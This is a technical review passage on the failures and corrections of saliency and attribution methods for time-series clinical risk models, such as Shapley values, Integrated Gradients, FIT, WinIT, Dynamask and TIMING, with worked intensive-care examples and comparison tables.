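A serious problem with independent replacement is that it can create impossible records. The patient with a blood pressure of 90/45 has a mean pressure of 60. If the analyst replaces that mean with another patient's value, the altered record might have a systolic pressure of 90 and a mean of 95, but mean pressure can't be higher than systolic pressure. The model wasn't trained on any such record, so its output there may be more or less arbitrary, yet that output is still averaged into the score. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes this as splicing records together, and points out that it would be justified only if all the inputs were independent.

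Unrealistic inputs affect gradient methods too, though less visibly. The gradient for mean pressure describes the effect of changing it slightly while the other two pressures stay fixed, which gives a record in which the three no longer fit together. Integrated Gradients has the same problem even if every record on the path from the reference to the patient is realistic, because it calculates the gradient for each cell separately at each point.

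Removing more of the record makes the input less like the data the network was trained on. In *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring*, Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) note that removing every component of a heart-rate signal leaves a row of zeros, which can change a network's output simply because nothing like it appeared in training. To avoid this, their method always keeps a component based on the average of the training data.

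Conditioning avoids impossible records only if the analyst can estimate which values are typical given the others. Aas and colleagues tried several ways of estimating this, and the best one depended on how the data were distributed. Their simulations had at most ten variables, whereas a map with 16 rows and 48 columns has 768 cells, and the estimate would have to cover any subset of them. A poor estimate brings back unrealistic records or assigns importance to the wrong measurements.

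### Three small models from 2026

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (preprint, July 2026) examines these problems for measurements repeated over time. It concerns forecasting, where a model predicts the next values of a series, and global explanations, which average the scores over many records. A saliency map of one patient's risk of death involves neither, but the preprint's models are simple enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

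Each model reads an earlier value $x_1$ and a current value $x_2$ of one variable:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the current value is $\delta$ times the earlier one plus random noise. For $f_3$, it is exactly $\delta$ times the earlier one, so the term in brackets is always zero and $f_3$ makes the same forecasts as $f_1$. According to the preprint, a good method should give the earlier value a score of zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$, and a score above zero for $f_2$, which uses it directly. These are the scores for the earlier value:

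| Method | $f_1$ (should be zero) | $f_2$ (should be above zero) | $f_3$ (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

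The gradient methods handle $f_1$ and $f_2$ correctly but give the earlier value a nonzero score for $f_3$. The slope of $f_3$ with respect to $x_1$ is $-\gamma\delta$, which is how the output would change if the earlier value changed and the current one did not. That never happens in these data, so the gradient reflects the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

Whether this is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. The formula for $f_3$ contains the earlier value, and a developer would not learn this from a score of zero. At a hospital where the two values were related differently, $f_1$ and $f_3$ would give different forecasts. For someone who only wants to know what drives forecasts on the present data, the score is misleading.

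The preprint's own standard also fails for $f_3$. It counts an input as important only if that input adds information about the forecast beyond what the other inputs provide. When the current value is an exact multiple of the earlier one, each can be calculated from the other, so neither adds information. By that standard, the current value should also score zero, even for $f_1$, which uses no other input. Exact copies in a patient's record, such as carried-forward values, would create the same problem.

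The preprint's main theorem states that SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, fails for at least one combination of model and data. The proof uses a model of the same form as $f_1$ and asserts that both kinds of Shapley value give the earlier measurement a nonzero score. This conflicts with the table, where KernelSHAP gives that measurement a score of 0.00.

The lactate example resolves the conflict. It is $f_1$ with $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.8$. Conditioning gives the earlier lactate 0.8, as in the proof, but independent replacement gives it exactly zero. KernelSHAP replaces inputs independently, so the table is right and the proof is wrong about independent replacement. The theorem still holds because it requires only that some failure exists, and $f_1$ is an example for conditional Shapley values and $f_3$ for independent replacement.

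Part of the confusion comes from the word "marginal". Most of the literature uses it for independent replacement. The preprint's appendix uses it for a conditional quantity, the average output given one known measurement minus the overall average. The appendix also shows that this quantity can have the same size for a model that ignores the earlier value and one that relies on it. For the earlier lactate, it is 1.6 under $f = x_2$, which ignores that value, and −1.6 under $f = x_2 - 1.6x_1$, which relies on it.

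FIT and WinIT, which replace a removed value with one that is plausible given other data, gave the earlier value a score of 0.00 for $f_2$, although $f_2$ uses it directly. The preprint describes these two methods and Dynamask, which learns a mask over the record, as the most promising starting points because they gave no false scores for $f_1$ and $f_3$. But a method that always scored the earlier value zero would do equally well on those two models. A white cell (a score of zero) from FIT or WinIT is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a measurement.

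Dynamask's success is also marginal. Its score of 0.01 for $f_2$ counts as a correct detection, while TS-MULE's 0.01 for $f_1$ counts as a false one. A cut-off of 0.02 would reverse both judgments.

### Trends, rhythms and variability

A model can also respond to a pattern that no single cell contains, such as a falling trend, an irregular heart rhythm or a loss of normal variability. The importance then doesn't belong to any one cell, unlike in the earlier cases, where the difficulty was choosing the right cell.

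Suppose four heart rates are 70, 90, 70 and 90 beats/min, all normal, and a model's output is their variance, which is 100. Integrated Gradients gives each value a score of 25 when the reference is a steady 80, so the map is one even colour. It shows that heart rate mattered but not that its variability did.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) found in *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance* that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) failed systematically on simulated series when the class depended on a property such as the dominant frequency. In a longer study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), they ran ten experiments on series made of sine waves with some noise. In four experiments, the class depended on a short pattern that took up a fifth of the series, placed at the start, middle or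 end or at random. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or amplitude of the main wave, and the maps were not interpretable.

Poor models don't explain this result, since the convolutional network classified 96% of the series correctly in the frequency and phase experiments and more than 99% in the amplitude experiments. Its accuracy was only 62% in the experiments with a short pattern. The LSTM was right only 52% of the time in the phase experiments, so its maps there show little about the saliency methods. Over-weighting within a time step can't explain the result either, because each series had a single variable. Schröder and colleagues also used real vibration recordings from machine bearings, but no patient data.

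Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a network by hand so that they would know the right answer. One of its filters passes slow waves and the other passes fast ones, with the division at 2.5 Hz (cycles per second). Given a wave of 1 Hz or 4 Hz, Integrated Gradients highlighted time points at regular intervals, which didn't reveal what the network was doing. They then calculated the scores for frequencies instead of time points:

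$$R_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $T$ converts the series into components $z$, and $T^{-1}$ converts them back into a series that the original model can take as input. (This form is for real-valued components; frequencies need a version for complex numbers.) The new map put the importance at 1 Hz for the slow wave and at 4 Hz for the fast one.

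This approach is limited because an analyst has to choose the components before knowing what the model uses. A frequency map will not make a slow downward trend easy to see. Kuschel and colleagues choose components that specialists already recognise, for example by splitting a wrist sensor's signal into gravity and movement. They object to marking time points because, when several are highlighted, a reader can't tell whether each matters alone or only in combination with the others.

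### When a map marks one point of a falling trend

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure falls steadily from 90 to 65 mmHg over six hours. A model fits a straight line to the six values and adds 0.04 to the risk for each mmHg per hour of decline. The pressure falls by 5 mmHg per hour, so the model adds 0.20. This is how Integrated Gradients divides the 0.20 with three different constant pressures as the reference:

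| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure (mmHg) | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Reference 90 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Reference 77.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Reference 65 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |

All three rows use the same model and patient. The brightest cell is at hour 6 with a reference of 90, and at hour 1, when the pressure was highest, with a reference of 65.

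A clinician can infer from the map with a reference of 90 that the pressure at hour 6 raised the predicted risk compared with a pressure of 90 at that hour. The pressure fell by the same amount every hour, so the map is not evidence that something happened at hour 6. The model responded to the decline rather than to a low pressure, and it would add no risk for a patient with a steady pressure of 65. The reading at hour 1 also mattered, even though its cell is white, because the fitted decline would have been much less steep if that reading had been 65 instead of 90.

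A developer can check whether the model uses the level or the trend by running it twice more. Adding 10 mmHg to all six values changes the level but not the trend, so if the prediction stays the same, the model is using the trend. Replacing all six values with their average, 77.5, removes the trend but keeps the level, and here it would lower the predicted risk by 0.20. Both altered records are fairly realistic, unlike a record in which only one hour changes.

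### Scoring related measurements as a group

Many of these disagreements disappear when the analyst gives related measurements a single score. In the lactate example, the two lactates have a combined score of 2 with either kind of Shapley value. The scores for the three blood pressures add up to 0.30 in both Model A and Model B, and those for the six hours of falling pressure add up to 0.20 with any of the three references.

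Grouping also corrects rankings. Suppose a model's map gives systolic, diastolic and mean pressure 0.10 each and creatinine 0.15. Creatinine ranks first, although the three blood pressure measurements together contributed twice as much. Aas and colleagues make the same point about related variables that each miss the top ten but would make it as a group.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, suggest grouping variables either by meaning, such as all blood pressures, or by how strongly they are related in the data. They see no single best grouping and recommend comparing several. The analyst can score each group as one unit or add up the scores of its members. For conditional Shapley values, they prove that the two results agree if the groups are independent and the model adds up a separate contribution from each. Neither condition is likely in intensive care, where blood pressure,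 lactate and drug doses change together, so it is better to score the group directly.

As a check on an existing map, this takes three steps:

1. Before looking at the map, put measurements that describe the same thing into one group, including successive values of one laboratory test.
2. Hide each group as a whole, and fill it with all the corresponding values from one other patient. This keeps the systolic, diastolic and mean pressures consistent with one another.
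3. Compare the ranking of the groups with the ranking of the individual rows. If blood pressure ranks high as a group but none of its rows does, the map has divided its importance.

The result should appear as one bar per group, not as a score copied into every cell.

Group scores also have limits. Filling in another patient's blood pressures can still produce an unlikely record, such as a normal pressure alongside a very high dose of norepinephrine. Importance can still shift between related groups, such as lactate and blood pressure. A group score can't show whether a model relies on the current lactate or the earlier one. To find out, a developer has to score them separately and decide whether the scores should be true to the model or to the data.

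## Correcting a map or using a method made for time series

A developer with a misleading map can correct it or compute a new one with a method designed for time series. The methods below leave the hospital's model unchanged, so they can't help when the model itself relies on the wrong measurements. Most differ in what they replace a removed measurement with, and each choice can introduce its own errors.

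### Rescaling an existing map

Ismail and colleagues proposed Temporal Saliency Rescaling after finding that maps located the right time steps better than the right variables. The procedure works with any saliency method. It measures how much that method's map changes when part of the record is missing:

1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$ for the record $X$.
2. For each time step $t$, set every variable at that step to zero and compute the map again for the masked record $\bar X$. The score of the time step is the total change over all cells:

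$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum_{i,s} \big|R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(\bar X)\big|$$

3. Give a score of zero to all cells in time steps that fall below a threshold. In each remaining step, mask one variable at a time and add up the changes in the same way to get $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$.
4. Multiply the two scores: $R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t} = \Delta_i^{\text{feature}} \times \Delta_t^{\text{time}}$.

The toy model from earlier, whose risk depends only on lactate and heart rate at hour 6, shows how this removes the stripe that comes from hiding a whole column. Rescaling masks each variable separately (here with its reference value) and repeats the column occlusion:

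| Hour 6 | Lactate | Heart rate | Potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from hiding the whole column | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total change in the map after masking this variable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rescaled score (column score 0.90) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

Masking lactate removes the joint effect, so all three scores in the column drop to zero, a total change of 0.90, while masking potassium changes nothing.

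The rescaled scores have no sign and are no longer in percentage points of risk. They also depend on the other measurements in the same hour. Suppose a model adds up its inputs, and Integrated Gradients gives 0.30 to lactate at hour 6, 0.10 to heart rate at hour 6 and 0.10 to heart rate at hour 2. The column scores are 0.40 for hour 6 and 0.10 for hour 2, so the rescaled scores are 0.12, 0.04 and 0.01. The two heart rates contributed equally to the prediction, but the later one looks four times as important because it shares an hour with lactate.

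Rescaling can also fail completely with some combinations of model and method. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every record, so masking never changes the gradient map and every rescaled score is zero. Rescaling also can't reliably recover an event that the original method misses. In the earlier example of a heart-rate jump that acts like a switch, the gradient at hour 2 is zero with or without the jump, so hour 2 never passes the threshold.

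On artificial data, Ismail and colleagues measured a clear but partial improvement. These are the areas under the precision and recall curve for a temporal convolutional network, with the large box of informative cells in a fixed or moving position:

| Method | Fixed box | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| DeepLIFT with Shapley values | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

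Precision improved more than recall, as expected from a method that removes unimportant variables. On the moving box, precision rose from 0.229 to 0.326 and recall from 0.394 to 0.456. But switching from the gradient to DeepLIFT with Shapley values, without any rescaling, gave more than half of the moving-box gain.

Rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad uses random noise, so two maps of the same record differ slightly, and rescaling counts this difference as an effect of masking. Using the same noise for every map would probably reduce the problem.

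### What rescaling costs, and a flaw in the cheaper version

Each masked record needs a new map. For $T$ time steps and $N$ variables, Ismail and colleagues put the cost at $T + T(1-\alpha)N$ map calculations, where $\alpha$ is the share of time steps that the procedure skips. (Their pseudocode uses the same letter for the threshold itself.) They also describe two cheaper versions. One masks variables in groups, and the other scores each whole row and each whole column once and multiplies the results. Yeo and colleagues use MIMIC-III records with 48 hourly steps and 135 variables, for which the costs are:

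| Version | Map calculations per prediction |
|---|---|
| Skip no time steps | 6,528 |
| Skip 90% of time steps | 696 |
| Skip 90% and mask variables in groups of five | 178 |
| Score rows and columns separately ($T + N$) | 183 |

If each map uses Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, 696 maps require 34,800 gradient calculations. For a week of HiRID data, with 2,016 time steps and 231 variables, a single prediction would require about 48,600 maps even after skipping 90% of the time steps.

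Scoring rows and columns separately is cheap, but it can't tell which variable mattered at which time. Suppose heart rate matters only at hour 1 and lactate only at hour 3. Both rows and both columns get a score of 1, so multiplying them marks four cells:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| Lactate | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 1 |

The full version should avoid this, because masking heart rate at hour 3 alone would change nothing. But the published pseudocode is inconsistent. The written instruction is to mask variable $i$ at time $t$, while the formula sets $\bar X_{i,:} = 0$, which in the paper's notation is the variable's whole row. Masking the whole row gives heart rate the same score at every hour that passes the threshold, so the two cells are wrongly highlighted again. Developers should therefore check whether their software masks the single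 cell or the whole row.

### Replacing measurements with plausible values

Setting a measurement to zero can create a record that no patient could have. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, instead trained a second network, a generator, to produce plausible values. Their method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), is for models that update their prediction at every step, and it scores how well one new measurement explains the latest change:

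$$I(i,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the current prediction and $p_{t-1}$ is the previous one. To compute $p_t^{(i)}$, FIT gives the model the patient's past and the new value of variable $i$, and the generator uses both to fill in the other variables at time $t$. FIT averages the predictions over several random draws. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are the same.

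Suppose the risk rises from 10% to 40%, which makes the first term 0.31. If the model predicts 30% when it receives only the new lactate, the second term is 0.02, so lactate scores 0.29. If it still predicts 10% when it receives only the new potassium, potassium scores zero. A temperature that lowered the estimate to 5% would score −0.24, because 5% is further than 10% from the current prediction of 40%. A measurement that explains a fall in risk also has a positive score, so the sign doesn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.

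FIT can miss a joint effect. Suppose a high lactate raises the risk only when the heart rate is also high. If the generator fills in a normal heart rate, the high lactate doesn't change the predicted risk. A high heart rate doesn't change it either if the generator fills in a normal lactate, so both score zero. Tonekaboni and colleagues allow for this by scoring sets of variables together, but the analyst has to choose the sets.

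Related variables cause the opposite error. If a patient's heart rate is high, the generator may fill in a high lactate too, so heart rate gets a positive score even when the model uses only lactate. Many measurements worsen together in intensive care, so this error could mark most of a column as important. That may be one reason Leung and colleagues saw FIT mark most of a column. Tonekaboni and colleagues show in a small example that an irrelevant variable scores zero, but they assume the variables are independent.

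FIT also assumes that a measurement affects the prediction immediately. Leung and colleagues tested this on artificial series in which the correct label switched from 0 to 1 either at the first spike in one variable or two steps later. The delay reduced the area under FIT's precision-recall curve from 0.803 to 0.002. Their method, Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT), scored 1.0 without the delay and 0.996 with it.

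WinIT looks at later predictions as well. To score variable $i$ at step $a$ for the prediction at step $b$, it compares two removals:

$$I(i,a,b) = \big|p_b - p_b^{(i,\,a:b)}\big| - \big|p_b - p_b^{(i,\,a+1:b)}\big|$$

The generator replaces the variable from step $a$ to step $b$ in $p_b^{(i,\,a:b)}$, but only from step $a+1$ in $p_b^{(i,\,a+1:b)}$, which keeps the value at step $a$ in the record. The difference measures what that value adds. When $b=a$, only the first term applies. The final score averages over the predictions in a window, which was 10 steps long in the main experiments.

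This design should handle carried-forward values well. Suppose the lactate of 4.0 mmol/l from 06:00 fills every cell through 11:00, and the model uses only the latest column. Replacing lactate from 06:00 onwards removes the high value and lowers the predicted risk at 11:00 by, say, 0.30. If the replacement starts at 07:00, the generator still has the 4.0 from 06:00 and, if it has learned that values usually repeat, fills in 4.0 again. The prediction barely changes, so the method assigns the 0.30 to 06:00, when the laboratory took the sample. This works only if the window covers at least six columns.

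The same arithmetic can credit an early value that the model ignores. In the example with two related lactates, the model uses only the current value of 2, and the generator would predict 1.6 from the earlier one. Replacing both changes the output by 2, while replacing only the current one changes it by 0.4. WinIT would therefore give 1.6 to the earlier lactate and 0.4 to the current one. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* measured a score of 0.00 for the earlier value in a similar model, so its generator or implementation must have behaved differently. As with conditional Shapley values, such a map shows when the information arrived rather than which cell the model used.

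WinIT's generator also predicts a variable only from earlier data, so it can still produce unrealistic records. For example, it can fill in a normal lactate for the same hour in which a very low blood pressure was measured.

Both methods require training a generator and running the model many times. For a 48-by-135 record, WinIT needs about 176,000 runs if it uses a 10-step window, three draws per estimate and a separate run for every combination. Leung and colleagues found that the running time grows in proportion to the window length.

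The standard generators are also designed for data with a value in every cell, but most cells in hospital records are empty. Yeo and colleagues tried several ways to adapt FIT and WinIT to these records. The version that worked best used no generator and deleted the measurements instead. This makes the methods usable but loses the plausible replacements that were their main advantage.

### Learning which cells the prediction needs

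Another approach looks for a small set of cells that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, call their method Dynamask. It learns a mask with a value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for every cell and replaces the patient's value with

$$m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

where $\mu_{t,i}$ is an average of the same variable over nearby time steps. A mask value of 1 keeps the measurement, and 0 replaces it with the average. Dynamask then adjusts the mask to minimise

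$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$$

The first term is the change in the prediction. The second sorts the mask values and compares them with a list in which a chosen fraction $a$ are ones and the rest zeros, which pushes the mask to keep that fraction of the cells. The third penalises jumps in the mask values between neighbouring time steps. The analyst repeats the process for several values of $a$ and picks the smallest that keeps the prediction within a set tolerance.

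Dynamask addresses over-weighting within a time step, because marking an unnecessary variable uses up part of the allowed area. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested it on a handcrafted model that summed the squares of known cells in a 50-by-50 grid. Occlusion, permutation, Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values all had a precision between 0.99 and 1.00 on this model, so almost none of the cells they marked were ones it ignored. This supports the suspicion that trained models cause part of the striping in saliency maps, although a sum of squares has no shared input layer that could spread importance across a column.

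Dynamask's advantage in that test was higher recall. It reached 0.58 when few variables mattered and 0.68 when few time steps mattered, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the other methods in both cases. Part of this advantage comes from Dynamask pushing scores towards 0 or 1. In a sum of squares, a small value contributes little, so Integrated Gradients is right to give it a low score, but this lowers its recall.

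Dynamask can miss an important variable whose values are steady, because it replaces them with a local average. Suppose a patient's lactate stays at 4.0 mmol/l for twelve hours and the model predicts a high risk because of it. The average of the nearby hours is also 4.0, so replacing these values changes nothing, and Dynamask can leave the lactate row blank even though the prediction depends on it. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) used an average of earlier values and interprets a low mask value to mean that this average could replace the current reading. The variable may still be important.

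The penalty on jumps can also join separate events. If a model uses lactate at hours 2 and 4 but not at hour 3, the correct mask for the six hours is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, which has four jumps. Marking hour 3 as well gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which has two. With a large enough $\lambda_c$, the map will show one continuous episode from hour 2 to hour 4, even though the model didn't use hour 3. Crabbé and van der Schaar present this term as optional, for users who expect or prefer smooth maps, and setting $\lambda_c$ to zero removes it.

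A mask also doesn't show whether a measurement raises or lowers the predicted risk, and a small mask can omit a measurement that would have been enough on its own. For example, if either a high lactate or a low blood pressure is enough for a high-risk prediction, keeping one of them preserves the prediction, so the mask may leave the other blank.

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objects that a local average is a poor replacement when a series has long-range patterns. If a signal has a regular spike every hour, removing one spike creates a break that the model may react to, even though a regular spike carries no news. His method, ExtremalMask, therefore learns the replacement together with the mask:

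$$\min_{m,\,\mathrm{NN}}\; \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(m\,x + (1-m)\,\mathrm{NN}(x))\big)$$

$\mathrm{NN}(x)$ is a network that takes the whole record as input and produces a replacement for every cell. Without the second penalty, it could copy the record exactly. The prediction would then stay the same even with every mask value at zero, and the map would be empty. The penalty discourages copying by pulling the replacements towards zero, which in standardised data is the average patient.

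The penalty doesn't remove the problem for values near the average. Enguehard set both weights to 1. Suppose the prediction depends on the exact standardised value $x$ in one cell. Marking the cell adds 1 to the loss, while copying its value into the replacement adds $|x|$. For a value three standard deviations from the mean, marking adds less. For a value half a standard deviation away, copying adds only 0.5, so the cell can stay unmarked despite its importance. A real network won't copy every value perfectly, but the objective still favours copying values near the average. A normal blood pressure that lowers the predicted risk is therefore especially easy to miss.

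ExtremalMask needs only one optimisation, because it has no fraction $a$ to tune. On an artificial data set with three variables, it had higher precision than Dynamask (0.885 compared with 0.711) and slightly higher recall (0.781 compared with 0.763). Integrated Gradients had the highest precision of the three, 0.918, but a recall of only 0.454. ExtremalMask also requires a full grid. Yeo and colleagues could not adapt it reliably to sparse hospital records and left it out of their main comparison.

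### Holding parts of the record fixed

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, keep Integrated Gradients but change its path. The ordinary method with a reference of zeros shrinks all of a patient's values together and then restores them in step. The shrunken records may look unlike any real patient, and the relationships between hours stay the same throughout. TIMING holds randomly chosen segments of the record at the patient's actual values while the rest moves:

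$$R_{i,t} = x_{i,t}\; \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\alpha\, M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\, d\alpha \;\Big|\; M_{i,t}=1\right]$$

In the mask $M$, a 1 marks a cell that moves and a 0 marks a cell that stays fixed. The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication of the grids, and $\mathbb{E}_M$ is the average over random masks in which the cell being scored moves. By default, TIMING draws 50 segments, each 10 to 48 steps long.

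In the toy model, for example, lactate and heart rate together add 0.30 to the risk. When both values move along the path, each gets 0.15. When heart rate is already at the patient's value, lactate gets the full 0.30. If that happens half the time, lactate's average score is 0.225. Heart rate also gets 0.225, for a total of 0.45.

So the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. A caption can't describe them as shares of the patient's risk, and subtracting two consecutive maps no longer explains a change in risk. For a model that adds up separate contributions from each cell, TIMING gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, because no cell's contribution depends on the other cells. TIMING can therefore improve a map only where inputs interact.

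Fixed segments bring the intermediate records closer to the patient's, but they can create abrupt steps. If lactate stays at 4.0 mmol/l until hour 20 and is halfway to the average at hour 21, a model that reacts to sudden falls may respond to this artificial fall. TIMING also still uses gradients, so a shared input layer still applies its factor to a whole column.

Its main practical advantage is speed. Jang and colleagues draw one random mask for each point on the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for every mask, and report that the method takes about 0.04 seconds per record. Because the masks are random, two runs can give slightly different maps unless the analyst fixes the random seed.

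### Scoring groups of variables over periods of time

When several related measurements change together, a score for each cell can divide their importance arbitrarily. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, compute Shapley values for blocks, each of which combines a group of variables with a period of time. The method builds the blocks from the data:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of variables depends on each other in the training data, using a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, and cluster the variables into groups.
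2. For each group, split the patient's record wherever the distribution of values changes significantly. Blood pressures and laboratory results can therefore have different periods.
3. Reveal the blocks in random order, with average values in the blocks that are still hidden, and record how much each block changes the prediction.

With $K$ random orders, the score of block $p$ is

$$\phi_p \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[f\big(x_{B_k \cup \{p\}}\big) - f\big(x_{B_k}\big)\Big]$$

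where $B_k$ is the set of blocks revealed before $p$ in order $k$, and $x_{B_k}$ is the record with only those blocks visible.

Scoring blocks takes much less computation than scoring cells because there are few blocks. On electricity data with seven variables and 128 time steps, Kim and Park had about 24 blocks instead of 896 cells. Fifty random orders of the blocks then require about 1,200 model runs.

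The software introduces errors when it turns block scores back into a grid by spreading each score evenly over the block's cells. Suppose one block contains lactate and potassium for six hours and has a score of 0.30. Each of its 12 cells gets 0.025, including the potassium cells, even if the model uses only lactate. This recreates the over-weighting that other methods are meant to remove. If a second block has two cells and a score of 0.10, each cell gets 0.05 and looks twice as important as a cell in the first block, although the second block contributed a third as much. A chart with one bar per block avoids both errors.

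The blocks also limit how precisely the method can place importance in time. Kim and Park set a minimum length of about a tenth of the record for most data sets, which would be about five hours in a 48-hour stay. A sudden change in the last hour would then share a block with the four hours before it.

Another assumption is that the same variables belong together for every patient and throughout the stay. Heart rate and blood pressure may be closely related in one patient but not in another who is taking a drug that slows the heart. Kim and Park tested regrouping the variables within each period, using artificial data in which the relationships changed halfway through. Regrouping raised the overlap between the highlighted and correct cells only from 0.531 to 0.545 and increased the running time by 70%. They also caution that their main artificial test favours their method, because the planted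 signals were themselves blocks.

### Reading patterns from inside the model

The methods so far all score parts of the input. The Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder, which Yeo and colleagues developed, starts from the model's internal calculations. A transformer, for example, represents each measurement by a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the record. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these lists from a dictionary of 1,280 patterns that it shares across patients:

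$$\hat h_{t,v} = \sum_k a_k(t)\, W_{k,v}\, p_k + b$$

Here $\hat h_{t,v}$ is the rebuilt list for variable $v$ at hour $t$, and $a_k(t)$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at that hour. $W_{k,v}$ says how much the pattern involves variable $v$ and is nonzero for at most three variables, $p_k$ is the pattern's own list of numbers, and $b$ is a constant. Each pattern can be active in up to four time windows, which have a bell shape:

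$$g(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The centre $\mu$ and the width $\sigma$ depend on the patient, with $\sigma$ between half an hour and 12 hours.

Yeo and colleagues train a second network, the selector, to weight each patient's windows, because rebuilding the model's internal state doesn't show which patterns affect the prediction. The weights can total at most 64. They train the selector so that the selected windows alone reproduce the model's log-odds and leaving them out weakens the prediction by a set margin. The map can then show, for instance, a pattern of shock over several hours instead of scattered blood pressures and drug doses.

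This approach accounts for importance that comes from a combination of measurements over time. It also avoids inventing replacement values for the patient's record, but the model's final layers still have to process rebuilt internal states, which may be unlike those they were trained on.

The method assumes that the numbers attached to a measurement are mainly about that measurement. But a transformer mixes information between cells, so the numbers for lactate at hour 6 may contain information about blood pressure at hour 2. The map would then assign importance to the wrong variable and time. Yeo and colleagues report that one of their five models, STraTS, doesn't keep the variables separate enough for the method to work as intended.

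Some of the clinical order in the patterns also comes from the autoencoder's training. One penalty encourages each pattern to use variables from a single organ system, according to a list that Yeo and colleagues supply. Removing the time windows and the organ-system structure lowers their measure of how far patterns keep to one system from 91.9% to 36.9%, with little effect on faithfulness. Tidy patterns are therefore weak evidence that the prediction model itself separates its inputs by organ system. If the model combines kidney and heart measurements into one signal, the dictionary may split that signal in two.

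A language model labels the patterns after seeing examples from patients. A wrong label can mislead a clinician even if the pattern is right.

Developers need access to the model's internals and have to train a new dictionary and selector, with about 900,000 parameters in total, for each model. Yeo and colleagues have tested the method only on 48-hour records, and a stay of another length would need changes to the design.

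### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table includes some simpler corrections from earlier sections, which are often worth trying first.

| Failure | Candidate remedies | Main risk of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unimportant variables score high because they share a time step with an important one | Hide variables separately; Temporal Saliency Rescaling; Dynamask or ExtremalMask | Rescaling exaggerates busy hours; masks can omit steady, average or backup values |
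| Early events fade from a recurrent network's map | Occlusion or WinIT; retraining with input-cell attention | WinIT can credit early values that the model ignores; retraining produces a different model |
| A measurement affects the prediction only later | WinIT | Misses delays longer than its window |
| Successive maps look inconsistent | Subtract maps whose scores add up to the prediction; FIT | FIT misses delayed and joint effects |
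| Carried-forward copies receive the importance | Add up Shapley or Integrated Gradients scores over the copies; WinIT | WinIT depends on a generator that has learned to repeat values |
| Related measurements divide the importance | One score per group; GroupSegment-SHAP | Spreading a block's score over its cells marks unimportant ones |
| Replacement values create unrealistic records | FIT or WinIT with a generator; TIMING | Generators can be wrong; TIMING can create abrupt steps, and its scores don't add up |
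| Importance belongs to a pattern, not to single cells | Remove the trend or the level and rerun the model; Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder | The autoencoder's penalties impose part of the structure |
| The model itself responds to irrelevant measurements | Change or retrain the model | A tidier map can hide the fault if the model stays the same |

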